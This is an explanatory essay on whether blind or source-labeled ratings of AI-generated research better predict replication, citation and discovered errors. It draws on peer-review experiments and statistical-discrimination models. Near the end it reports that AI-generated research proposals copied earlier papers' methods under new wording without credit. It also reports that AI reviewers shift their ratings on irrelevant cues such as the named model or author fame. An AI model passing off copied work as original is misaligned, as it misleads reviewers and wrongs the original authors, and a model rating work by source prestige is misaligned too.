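# Do Blind or Source-Labeled Ratings of AI Research Better Predict How the Work Turns Out?

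## Two ways of rating research, and what it means for one to predict better

When an AI system produces a research paper or proposal, the organizers of a review can tell the raters so or keep it from them, and the ratings may differ as a result. The question is which set of ratings better predicts whether the work's results hold up, whether anyone cites or uses it, and whether someone finds a mistake in it. Researchers have tested parts of this question, but nobody appears to have run the whole comparison on AI-generated research.

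Suppose an AI system comes up with the ideas for a paper, runs the experiments and writes the text. Two panels of ten experts read the identical text and score it from 1 to 10. One panel knows nothing about the paper's source (who or what produced it), and its scores, called blind ratings, average 6.4. The organizers tell the other panel that an AI system did the work, and that panel's scores, called source-labeled ratings, average 5.6.

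The 0.8 points missing from the labeled panel's average may reflect prejudice. But if AI-written papers fail more often than human papers that read equally well, the labeled panel made sensible use of a fact that the blind panel lacked. The two averages are consistent with either explanation. A third panel of better experts would not settle the question, because its members would also either know the source or not.

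Some of the gap may also come from disagreement between raters. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions to NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The *label effect* is the change in ratings caused by the source label alone, when the work stays the same. To measure it, an experimenter has to assign raters at random and use enough of them for such disagreement to average out.

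Even a perfectly measured label effect leaves the main matter open. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, surveys 52 published experiments on peer review and gives a compact way to see why. He writes a rating as

evaluation = g(Q, A, R, S) + noise

where Q stands for the submission's attributes and quality, A for the author's attributes, R for the reviewer's expertise and outlook, and S for the rules of the review system, anonymity among them. The two panels read the same paper, so Q is fixed, and the rules let the source through to only one of them. Subtracting one average from the other shows how strongly ratings respond to that. Whether they *ought* to respond depends on Q, and nobody can see Q when the panels meet. The experiments in his survey, Boudreau notes, do not observe true scientific quality at all.

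His account also suggests a solution, which is to treat ratings as predictions. Reviewers rarely rerun or reanalyze anything. They judge plausibility and rigor from indirect signs, and critics, replicators and later users often settle whether the work is correct years afterwards. Even a rating of a finished paper is therefore a prediction, and we can score it once an *outcome* is known. Four outcomes matter here.

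- Replication: someone repeats the study, or reruns its analysis, and gets the same result.
- Citation: later papers refer to the work.
- Use by others: people outside the original team build on the method, data or finding.
- A discovered error: someone finds a mistake, after the rating, that undercuts a claim.

The simplest replication check, rerunning a paper's code on its data, has recently become much easier. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems given a published paper's code and data reproduced its results about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark for this task fifteen months later. Rerunning the original code will not expose a badly designed experiment, so it is a weaker test than a new study. Outcomes can also be poor measures of a paper's quality for other reasons, for instance if readers avoid citing it because an AI wrote it.

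One paper's outcome gives little evidence about which kind of rating predicts better. Even if the paper replicates, the labeled panel's 5.6 may still have been a reasonable rating. To compare the two kinds, researchers need to have many papers rated both ways, follow up on each, and measure *predictive validity*, which is how strongly a set of ratings is associated with the later outcomes.

### Why this has become a practical question

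Machine-learning conferences have started to put a kind of source label on every paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues, already required authors to disclose any use of a language model in 2026. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section in each paper, which doesn't count toward the page limit. Authors must report AI help with tasks such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, proving claims and interpreting results. The policy only recommends disclosing AI help with drafting parts of the paper or editing it for readability. Authors remain responsible for everything in the submission, including any falsehood a language model introduced.

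ICLR 2027 also uses double-blind review, so reviewers do not see the authors' names (in single-blind review they do). They can still read in each paper what the AI did. Papers were due on 16 September 2026, and ICLR scheduled its decisions for 9 December.

The labels reviewers see in practice are less clear than the one in the two-panel example. Leysen and colleagues read the AI-use statements of 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. In 61 of them, the AI had only polished text, searched the literature or helped with similar chores, while 24 described an AI that did some of the research largely on its own. None of the statements reported either no AI use or a paper produced by an AI alone. Much of the AI use that reviewers see will therefore be a matter of degree, and some statements are too vague to classify. For example, "assist with writing this paper" could refer to a spelling check or a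 good deal of the research.

The laboratories that build AI systems report handing them more research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, though people there still judge which ideas and results to pursue. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, meaning that the AI completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. Both companies were measuring themselves, so the exact figures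 deserve some caution. But if the trend is real, people will spend more of their time deciding which AI-produced results to believe, and whoever organizes that work will have to choose what to tell them about the source.

### Order, level and added information

"Predicts better" can mean at least three things, and a set of ratings can do well on one and badly on another.

*Discrimination* is how well the ratings put works in the right order. It is good if the papers that later replicate mostly got higher ratings than the papers that fail, even if all the ratings were too high or too low. A common measure is rank correlation, which compares the papers' order by rating with their order by outcome. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation. Raters may also discriminate better at one end of the scale than the other. Boudreau concludes that peer review filters out unacceptable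 submissions more reliably than it ranks the good ones, so a sample with many very weak papers will make any panel look better at ranking than it is.

*Calibration* is how closely forecast probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If a well-calibrated panel gives each of a hundred papers a 70% chance of replicating, about seventy should replicate. A score of 6 out of 10 can't be checked this way because it isn't tied to a frequency. To measure calibration, either the raters have to state probabilities or an analyst has to convert their scores into probabilities using past results.

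The *Brier score* is a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. It is the average, across papers, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 every time gets 0.25. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both make the score worse, so it is best read alongside the rank correlation.

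*Incremental validity* is how much one set of ratings improves a prediction that already uses the other set. If blind and labeled panels have equal rank correlations with outcomes but misjudge different papers, the average of their ratings may predict outcomes better than either panel alone. For anyone who can run both panels, incremental validity matters more than which panel predicts better.

The table below shows forecasts for five hypothetical AI-generated papers, two of which later replicate. The blind panel's forecasts come first, followed by two sets of forecasts that a labeled panel might have given.

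| Paper | Replicated? | Blind forecast | Labeled: every paper loses 0.2 | Labeled: uneven losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | Yes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | No | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| E | No | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Brier score | | 0.230 | 0.166 | 0.098 |

The blind panel ranked the papers correctly except that it put B, which failed to replicate, above C, which replicated. But it expected about two thirds of the papers to replicate when only 40% did, so its Brier score was barely better than if it had answered 0.5 every time.

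### When every paper loses the same amount

In the fourth column, the label lowers each paper's rating by 0.2. B is still above C, and the rank correlation stays at 0.58. In any sample made up only of AI-generated work, if the label lowers every rating by the same amount, blind and labeled ratings have identical discrimination, however large the deduction is. Leysen and colleagues make the same point about conferences, where an equal loss for all papers would leave the ranking unchanged. The labeled ratings also have zero incremental validity, because anyone who has the blind ratings can calculate them by subtraction.

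Only calibration can differ. Here the deduction helped, since the blind panel had been too optimistic. There is a simple rule for when it does. Write *b* for the blind panel's average overshoot (0.66 minus 0.40, so 0.26) and *d* for the deduction. Then

labeled Brier score = blind Brier score − 2*db* + *d*²

and the labeled forecasts score better whenever the deduction is smaller than twice the overshoot. Now change the outcomes and leave every rating alone. Suppose that B and D had replicated too, so that four papers out of five held up. The blind panel was then slightly too pessimistic, and the label made matters worse: the blind Brier score is 0.11 and the labeled one 0.21. The label effect is 0.2 in both cases. It improved the forecasts in one and damaged them in the other, and within each case the two panels' rank correlations are equal, so a study that reported only rank correlations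 would find no difference between the panels either time.

Whether a calibration difference matters depends on what someone does with the ratings. A venue that accepts a fixed share of its submissions would make the same decisions from either column, apart from ties. A venue or funder with a fixed cutoff, such as a forecast of at least 0.6, would accept A, B and C on the blind forecasts but only A and B on the labeled ones. An analyst with enough past outcomes can correct a constant error in either panel's forecasts, and the two panels then predict equally well.

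For the label to change the *order*, something else has to happen, and there are only a few candidates.

If the sample also includes a human-written paper, F, that both panels put at 0.65, F comes fourth on the blind forecasts, behind A, B and C. The labeled forecasts are 0.2 lower for each AI paper, which moves F up to second, ahead of B and C. Moving F past B was a correction if F replicates, while moving it past C was a mistake if F fails. In a mixed sample, the label improves the order if AI papers fail more often than human papers with the same blind rating and the deduction is roughly the right size. A mixed sample can therefore test whether raters discount AI work as a class by the right amount, but it is a much weaker test of whether they can tell a good AI paper from a bad one.

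The deduction may also vary from paper to paper, as in the last column of the table. The average loss there is still 0.2, but B loses 0.5 and most of the others lose 0.1. That drops B below C and D and raises the rank correlation to 0.87, the highest possible with two successes and three failures. If C had taken the large deduction instead and B had lost only 0.1, the rank correlation would have fallen to 0.15 and the Brier score would have worsened to 0.27. Uneven deductions seem to occur, at least among AI reviewers. When Leysen and colleagues changed only the AI-use statement on real submissions, one model lowered its rating of 44 papers, raised 8 and left the rest unchanged, though some of those changes reflect the ordinary inconsistency of reviewing a paper twice.

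A review form alone can make a uniform deduction uneven. The ICLR-style form in that experiment has six levels for the overall rating. If every reviewer's opinion of every paper falls by the same small amount, the few papers just above a cutoff drop a full level, while the others keep their ratings.

Finally, the label may change how raters read. A rater who learns that an AI ran the experiments might open code she would otherwise have skipped and find that the test data leaked into training. Her lower rating then reflects a real flaw that the blind ratings do not. The label might equally make her stop reading early. In both cases the ranking of papers can change, even in a sample of only AI papers, and comparing the ratings with outcomes would show whether the change improved prediction.

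Some people would hide the source of the work, because a label invites raters to mark work down for who made it, which pushes their ratings away from its quality. Others would show the source, because it is evidence about how the work is likely to fail and where a rater should look. A third group distrusts the outcomes used to test the ratings. They argue that citations, use and even the search for errors may depend on who is known to have done the work, so ratings can predict these outcomes by reflecting the same prejudice.

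## The case for hiding the source from raters

People who would hide the source argue that it has no bearing on whether the work is sound. If a proof is valid, or an experiment supports its conclusion, that is true whether a person or an AI system did the work. If so, they argue, any reaction to the source can only add error to a forecast of whether the work will hold up.

In their 2024 philosophy article *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker defend a careful version of this view. They call information *task-irrelevant* if it is not good evidence for answering the rater's question. They think an author's name, employer and track record are usually task-irrelevant when the question is whether a study's methods or data are any good. Their examples involve human authors, but most of the reasoning carries over to AI systems.

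The argument for hiding the source fits forecasts of replication and discovered errors much better than forecasts of citation and use. Ballantyne and Celniker separate checking whether a paper's methods and arguments are sound from judging how interesting it is, which includes guessing how many researchers will take it up. Raters forecasting replication are mostly judging soundness, while raters forecasting citations are mostly judging interest, and a famous name is some evidence that a paper will be cited.

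They propose *presumptive blinding*: once a field has decided that some information is irrelevant to the task, reviewers should not see it unless hiding it turns out to have a significant downside. They claim that over many reviews, blinding removes one kind of error that reviewers cannot reliably avoid through good intentions, but not that it makes any reviewer accurate, since an impartial reviewer can still miss a fatal flaw.

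The Brier score shows what this claim needs. Let the deduction *d* now differ from paper to paper, and write *f* for the blind forecast that a paper will replicate and *y* for the outcome (1 or 0). Then

labeled Brier score = blind Brier score + average of *d*² − 2 × average of *d*(*f* − *y*)

where *f* − *y* is the error in the blind forecast. If the blind panel is right on average, and the size of the deduction has nothing to do with where that panel went wrong, the last term is zero. The label then makes the score worse by the average of *d*². For instance, if half the papers lose 0.1 and the other half lose 0.3, the damage is 0.05. That would take a respectable blind score of 0.20 to 0.25, no better than always answering 0.5.

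The dispute is about the last term. If the deductions fall mainly on papers that the blind panel overrated, the term is positive and the label's benefits can offset its drawbacks.

### The objection from track records

Hiding the source gives raters less information, so it is odd to expect better forecasts from them. Ballantyne and Celniker take this worry seriously. If 95% of an author's past papers are good, and a reviewer knows her own judgment is less reliable than that, she would do better to trust the track record than her blind assessment.

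Ballantyne and Celniker grant that knowing who wrote a paper could sometimes help a reviewer, but they argue that reviewers can't tell when it does. An author's public record leaves out the papers that nobody would publish, so it makes her work look better than it is. Researchers also change topics, methods and collaborators, and some relax after a promotion while their reputation stays high. Ballantyne and Celniker conclude that information that might help in theory, but that nobody knows how to weigh in practice, is best treated as task-irrelevant. They add that there is no clear evidence that blinding makes reviewers less accurate, and they cite an experiment with conference submissions in which reviewers who saw the authors' names predicted later outcomes no better than reviewers who did not.

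Parts of this reply are weaker when the author is an AI system. Ballantyne and Celniker remark that a researcher's new paper never matches the old ones the way one widget matches another from the same machine. A fixed version of an AI system is more like the machine. Its developer can run it on a hundred problems, then keep and count the failures, which nobody can do with a human researcher. But reviewers rarely get such a count, and they have very little information from which to estimate a failure rate. They get a sentence or two about what "generative AI tools" did, and most of the ICLR statements that Leysen and colleagues read don't name the model.

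Presumptive blinding also leaves room for disagreement, because Ballantyne and Celniker let each field decide what is relevant. In their example, an outsider documents music in Tibetan villages, and the researcher's background might affect the data by changing what the villagers are willing to show. A field could also decide that AI authorship is relevant. Ballantyne and Celniker don't require reviewers to stay blind permanently, either. In *tiered review*, a reviewer judges a study's methods before seeing its results, and a rater could likewise commit to a score before learning who or what produced the paper.

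### Famous names and the same paper

There is good experimental evidence that raters react to the source when the source is a person. The largest effect comes from *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022). Two members of the research team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua, an early-career research associate at the same institute, had 42. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

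Naming an author in the invitation can affect who agrees to review. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of those who answered agreed, compared with 30.7% when it named no one. For the main comparison, Huber and colleagues therefore used only the 313 reports from reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author and who saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript. The table shows the percentage of these reviewers who made each recommendation.

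| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 22.5 | 18.6 | 38.2 | 20.6 |
| None | 48.2 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Inoua (research associate) | 65.3 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

About one in five reviewers would have accepted the paper outright when Smith was named as the author, compared with one in fifty when Inoua was named. Reviewers also judged the paper more harshly when they saw Inoua's name than when they saw no name, mostly by recommending rejection instead of revision. Those who saw Smith's name gave higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. They could have answered that question from the manuscript, which was identical in every condition.

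This was a single paper by a very famous man, and ordinary differences in reputation seem to have a far smaller effect. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Review there is double-blind, but many authors post their papers online before it starts, so reviewers can look them up. Zhao and colleagues treated those papers as open and papers with no public version before the decisions as blind. They sorted the authors' institutions into ten tiers of prestige and measured how much the average rating rose per tier.

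Zhao and colleagues found that ratings on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10 rose by 0.071 points per institution tier for open papers and 0.050 for blind ones, when they averaged the tiers of a paper's authors. This difference adds up to about 0.19 points between the bottom tier and the top. When they used only the first author's institution, it was about 0.06 points and not statistically significant. Authors who post early also tend to come from higher-ranked institutions, so Zhao and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on the effect of visible reputation and do not claim that it is causal. They also describe an earlier study of five years of ICLR, which found that early posting had only a small effect on acceptance and that this effect was similar for more and less reputable authors.

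A small effect can still change decisions if it is concentrated near the acceptance cutoff. Reputation made the most difference to whether a paper's average rating exceeded about 3.5 among blind papers and about 4.5 among open ones, and 4.5 is closer to ICLR's cutoff. Reputation made almost no difference to very weak or very strong papers.

Zhao and colleagues had five AI models rate 600 of the submissions, changing only a line that described the author. Four of the models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the line described a famous researcher with over 100,000 citations than when it described a little-published one. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the study's default set-up produced an average gap of 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another.

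### Changing only the AI-use statement

None of those experiments involved AI authorship. Leysen and colleagues came much closer with an experiment that changed only the AI-use statement, although its reviewers were AI systems too. Their preliminary study, published by the University of Antwerp in November 2026, used several versions of each of 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. One version stated that nobody had used AI. Others reported help with writing, with code, or with the research itself. An "agent" version stated that AI tools had planned and run the experiments, analyzed the results and drafted the main text, with the authors reviewing each step. The extreme version stated that AI had done everything from the ideas to the writing.

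Six AI reviewers filled in ICLR's form twice for each version they received, producing 23,652 reviews. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google, which either gave a rating straight away or wrote a review first. The sixth, Jev, is a "decision model" that generates no text and returns a probability for each possible answer. Leysen and colleagues calculated Jev's rating both as the most likely of the form's six levels and as the probability-weighted average of those levels.

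Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research had no significant effect on any reviewer's ratings. The differences from the no-AI statement ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and no confidence interval went below −0.21. Every reviewer gave a significantly lower average rating when the statement said AI had done everything. Reviewers responded differently to the agent statement, as the table shows.

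| AI reviewer | How it rated | Agent statement | AI did everything | Accepted papers lost to the agent statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Most likely level | −0.11* | −2.42* | 13 points |
| Jev | Weighted average | −0.44* | −2.68* | 77 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rating only | −0.19* | −0.37* | 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | After a review | −0.13* | −0.27* | 10 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Rating only | −0.48* | −0.52* | 16 points |
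| Gemini 4 Argon | After a review | −0.32* | −0.43* | 8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rating only | −0.13 | −0.45* | 4 or fewer |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | After a review | −0.04 | −0.22* | 4 or fewer |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Rating only | −0.14 | −4.12* | 4 or fewer |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | After a review | −0.03 | −0.51* | 4 or fewer |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rating only | −0.09 | −0.42* | 4 or fewer |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | After a review | +0.03 | −0.47* | 4 or fewer |

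The middle columns give the change in average rating relative to the no-AI statement, on a scale from 0 to 10. An asterisk marks a change that stayed significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The last column comes from Leysen and colleagues' simulation of a venue where a single AI reviewer accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, ICLR 2026's acceptance rate. At first every paper carries the no-AI statement. Then one accepted paper at a time switches to the agent statement, and the reviewer's rating of that version decides whether the paper stays accepted. A paper can also drop out just because it is reviewed again, so the team subtracted the share of accepted papers that dropped out on a second review with the no-AI statement still in place. The estimates are rough because only about 41 papers are accepted in each run. The 95% interval for Sonnet's 18 points runs from 7 to 33,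 and its 10-point result after a written review was not significant once the correction was applied.

The 77 points for Jev mostly reflect how finely the averaged rating separates the papers. It took 111 different values across the 150 papers, and many accepted papers sat just above the cutoff, so a drop of only 0.44 in the rating put most of them below it. The most likely level can take only six values and often did not change. No real review form accepts ratings as fine as Jev's average, and Leysen and colleagues present that reading as hypothetical.

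Two results support hiding the source from raters. Jev's averaged rating fell by 0.73 points when the agent statement named ChatGPT, but by only 0.32 when it named Claude and 0.31 when it named Gemini, with the statement otherwise unchanged. It is hard to believe that experiments run with ChatGPT are so much less reliable than the same experiments run with Claude. Gemini 3.8 Flash deducted 4.12 points for full AI authorship when it rated immediately, but only 0.51 when it had to write a review first, as one would expect if the deduction had little to do with the paper's contents.

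Leysen and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that venues should consider requiring the statement without passing it on to an AI reviewer. They accept that someone might reasonably doubt experiments that an AI planned and ran. But doubt, they argue, should send a reviewer to the code and the data, and these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking either. They compare it with marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data. (A deduction could still be warranted if AI-run experiments do fail more often.)

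The study used only one wording for each level of AI use. Of the statements reporting AI use, only the one saying that AI did everything didn't also say that the authors take responsibility for the content, so some of the penalty may be for that omission. The language models also ran at low reasoning effort. And the six reviewers' ratings differed from each other far more than they changed in response to the agent statement. With the no-AI statement, Haiku's average rating was 3.95 and Jev's most likely rating averaged 8.43.

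### What human readers do

Leysen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a *human* reviewer's rating of a paper. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of text or comparison, and it is mixed.

Some of the evidence shows a penalty for work labeled as involving AI. Leysen and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Cheong and colleagues in which a line disclosing help from AI tools slightly lowered the ratings that both people and two language models gave a news article. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, describe an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke with German theses, where evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written even when the label was false. Rating theses this way would be close to rating source-labeled research.

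In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found a result in the other direction. They showed 69 readers with machine-learning training the abstracts of papers that predate ChatGPT. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one that a small language model wrote from the full paper, and the original as edited by the same model. The researchers told some readers which version they were reading and had the others guess. The informed readers gave all three versions higher average marks on trust, clarity and three other measures.

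Disclosure did not appear to lower ratings, but the AI-written abstracts gained the least from it on all five measures. On trust, rated from −2 to 2, readers who had to guess the source gave the AI-written abstracts an average of 0.51, the originals 0.38 and the edited ones 0.28. Informed readers gave them 0.54, 0.78 and 0.83, so the AI-written abstracts went from most to least trusted even though their average rose slightly. The sample is small, and Akpinar and colleagues report no direct test of informed against uninformed readers for each version, so this could be chance. If the difference is real, a study that tested only for a drop in the ratings of AI work would miss it.

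Another problem with calling the uninformed readers blind is that Akpinar and colleagues asked them to guess the source, and many described looking for signs of AI. They identified only 3 of the 33 AI-written abstracts as such and got 35 of all 98 guesses right, about what chance would give. Yet they thought it fairly likely that AI had played some part in every version, including the originals. If conference reviewers think the same way, hiding the source spreads suspicion of AI across human and AI papers alike, which may be fairer but does not remove the suspicion.

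Hazra and colleagues had 297 participants revise human-written or AI-generated abstracts to get them past 159 reviewers, and told only some participants the source. Participants who did not know the source changed the human-written abstracts more than the AI-generated ones, while those who knew edited both about equally. The reviewers never learned the source, and their decisions did not depend on it. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about labeled ratings, but it suggests that blind reviewers found the lightly edited AI abstracts about as acceptable as the human ones.

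In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used word frequencies to estimate how much of each 2024 and 2025 ICLR submission a language model had written. Reviewers who showed no sign of using AI themselves gave an average rating of 4.15 to papers above a 15% threshold and 5.12 to the others. This gap is not a label effect, because no label told the reviewers about the AI text and the two groups contain different papers. Sharma and colleagues report that AI-assisted papers were overrepresented among the weaker submissions. According to Leysen and colleagues, they also found that human reviewers marked down weak papers with detected AI text but not strong ones.

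### From a changed rating to a worse forecast

The label experiments all measure how raters react to the source (*d*), but none measures how the work turns out (*y*). They therefore cannot show that this reaction is unrelated to the blind raters' mistakes, which the case for hiding the source also requires.

The Nobel experiment used only one paper, so it can't show whether blind or labeled reviews better predict how work turns out. The anonymous reviews fell between the other two sets, but they weren't necessarily the most accurate. If Smith and Inoua's paper turned out to be excellent, the reviewers who saw Smith's name were closest to the truth, and if it turned out to be worthless, those who saw Inoua's name were.

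The ICLR data weakly suggest that reputation is informative. Even among blind papers, ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions, by 0.050 points per tier. Zhao and colleagues attribute this increase to the quality of the papers, and the additional 0.021 among open papers to deference to reputation. If they are right about the blind papers, prestige goes with quality, and a reviewer who knows she can misjudge a paper could reasonably adjust her rating slightly for prestige. In these data, that adjustment would look the same as deference.

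Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers who weren't told which papers contained AI text still rated those papers almost a point lower, which raises the same difficulty for AI. Telling reviewers about the AI would improve their forecasts if the blind ratings reflected only part of the weakness in such papers. If the blind ratings already reflected all of it, the label would lead reviewers to count the same weakness twice.

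## The case for telling raters the source

A rater has a text and perhaps a few hours to judge it. She can't see the attempts that failed before the one in the paper, so she doesn't know much of what decides whether the work holds up. The source may help predict what she can't see, and if it does, knowing it should improve her forecast. This could be true even if AI systems are good at research.

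Defenders of single-blind review have made this argument about authors' names. Boudreau describes a mid-2010s debate in the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, whose conference reviewers could see who had written each submission. Some participants thought the names gave reviewers valuable information about how good a speaker was or how large an audience would come. Boudreau takes the point seriously, because an author's reputation may be informative and hiding it could make reviewers less efficient when the manuscript alone leaves them unsure.

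The *American Economic Review*, the flagship journal of its field, tested double-blind review, later adopted it, and then dropped it in July 2011. In the test, which Blank published in 1991, the journal removed the authors' names from every second submission, out of about 1,500. It accepted 14.1% of the papers with names and 10.6% of those without. Even before search engines, referees who saw no name guessed the author correctly about 46% of the time. Crooked Timber's *should the american economic review drop double anonymous review* (2011) quotes the American Economic Association's explanation that search engines made anonymity hard to maintain and that blinding raised administrative costs. *Political Analysis*, a political science journal, was making a similar change, according to Times Higher Education.

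Those are practical reasons, not claims that names improve forecasts, and Blank's acceptance rates can't settle that question either.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) take nearly the same position on AI-generated research in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They advise against dismissing such work wholesale but think it needs extra scrutiny, and they suggest that software might help by flagging it for additional review.

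### How large a deduction the source can justify

Economists call the formal version of this argument *statistical discrimination*. An evaluator discriminates statistically when she treats two people with the same visible record differently because of her beliefs about their groups rather than dislike of either group. Edmund Phelps published a model of this kind in 1972, and Aigner and Cain reworked it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977).

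In their model, an employer wants to know an applicant's skill but sees only a test score, which equals the skill plus a random error. If skill and error both follow bell curves, the best forecast of the applicant's skill is

forecast = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

where γ is the variance of skill within the group divided by the variance of the test scores. It measures the test's reliability. With a perfect test, γ is 1 and the group average drops out of the forecast. With a worthless test, γ is 0 and the employer can do no better than the group average. Aigner and Cain were writing about black and white workers and about men and women, and they caution that paying people by expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy. The arithmetic applies to papers if a rater's reading takes the place of the test and the source takes the place of the group.

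Suppose a venue receives equal numbers of human and AI papers. On some scale of quality, the human papers average +0.5 and the AI papers −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each source. A rater's reading of a paper is its true quality plus an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Then γ is 0.5, so a rater who knows the source should forecast half her reading plus half the source's average. If she gives a human paper and an AI paper the same reading, her forecast for the AI paper should be 0.5 points lower.

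That is only half the true gap of 1 point, because the reading already reflects the other half. Raters who deduct the full point count part of the weakness twice.

Across both sources, quality has a variance of 1.25 (1 within each source and 0.25 between them), and readings have a variance of 2.25. Blind ratings therefore correlate with quality at √(1.25/2.25), or 0.745. The best labeled ratings reach 0.775. The table gives results for other deductions and for the case where human and AI papers are equally good on average.

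| Deduction from AI papers | Correlation with quality if AI papers average 1 point lower | Correlation with quality if the averages are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| 0.25 | 0.768 | 0.696 |
| 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.770 | 0.625 |
| 1.00 | 0.759 | 0.577 |
| 1.25 | 0.745 | 0.530 |
| 1.50 | 0.730 | 0.485 |

When the gap is real, the label helps only a little, but it can still help when raters misjudge the deduction badly. Raters can deduct up to 1.25 points, 2.5 times the warranted size, before labeled ratings predict outcomes less well than blind ones. The margin is smaller when forecasts are judged by average squared error. Labeled forecasts then become worse than the best blind forecasts once the deduction is about 1.9 times the warranted size.

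When the averages are equal, any deduction lowers the correlation. A 0.5-point deduction lowers it by 0.040, more than the 0.029 it adds when AI papers average 1 point lower. A rater who isn't sure whether there is a gap should deduct less. Deducting 0.25 points adds 0.023 to the correlation if the gap exists and takes away 0.011 if it doesn't.

So a rater can deduct something from AI papers without being prejudiced, and moderate overreaction need not ruin her forecasts. But when a human paper and an AI paper have the same true quality, the best labeled forecasts still favor the human paper by 0.5 points on average. Aigner and Cain point out the same problem for workers. An author whose AI-generated paper is excellent can fairly complain about a rater, even if the rater is making the most accurate forecasts she can.

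### When good writing is weaker evidence

The source can also matter when human and AI papers are equally good on average. Aigner and Cain consider an employer whose test measures skill less reliably in one group than in the other. A given score, high or low, should then move the employer's forecast less for that group.

Polished prose might make AI papers harder to judge in this way. A person who explains an experiment clearly has usually understood it, so a rater could reasonably take clear writing as a sign of careful work. A language model can write fluently about a flawed experiment as well as a sound one, so its prose may be weaker evidence of good research, and a rater's reading of an AI-generated paper may have a larger error.

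For example, if both sources have an average quality of 0 but the reading error is 1 for human papers and 2 for AI papers, the reliability γ is 0.5 for human papers and 0.2 for AI papers. A paper that reads 2 points above average should then get a forecast of 1.0 if a person wrote it and 0.4 if an AI did. For a paper that reads 2 points below average, the forecasts are −1.0 and −0.4, so the label should raise the rating of a bad-looking AI paper. Ratings that simply follow the reading correlate with quality at 0.53, and adjusting for the source raises the correlation to 0.59. That gain is about twice the one in the earlier example, and no flat penalty for AI work could produce it.

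The evidence from 2025 and 2026 that prose has become a weaker sign is suggestive but indirect. The clearest case comes from Gupta and Pruthi. An AI-generated proposal titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" described a way to measure how unsure a language model is of its answers. Every part of the method matched a part of a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, but the wording was new. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The original authors confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in an earlier study by Si and colleagues had read the proposal in a shuffled set of AI and human proposals and had not noticed the copying.

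Akpinar and colleagues' readers, who had to guess the source, trusted AI-written abstracts slightly more, which is consistent with this argument. But the ICLR reviewers in Sharma and colleagues' data gave lower scores to papers with AI text even though the papers weren't labeled, so good prose evidently did not hide all the weakness. The direct test would be to compare how well writing quality predicted later outcomes before and after language models became common, and neither study did this.

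### Knowing where to look

So far the label has changed only how a rater interprets what she has read, and this doesn't change the order of the AI papers. To rank them better, she has to learn something new about particular papers, and the label may help her decide what to check.

Gupta and Pruthi tested one such check. They asked 13 experts in natural language processing to assume that AI-generated research documents contained copied ideas and to search for the originals. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals, 4 proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and 10 papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi generated the new proposals using Si and colleagues' code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They generated five on each of twelve topics, and the expert on each topic chose three to examine.

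The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism because the documents credited none of these papers. They then wrote to the earlier papers' authors and revised the scores based on the replies.

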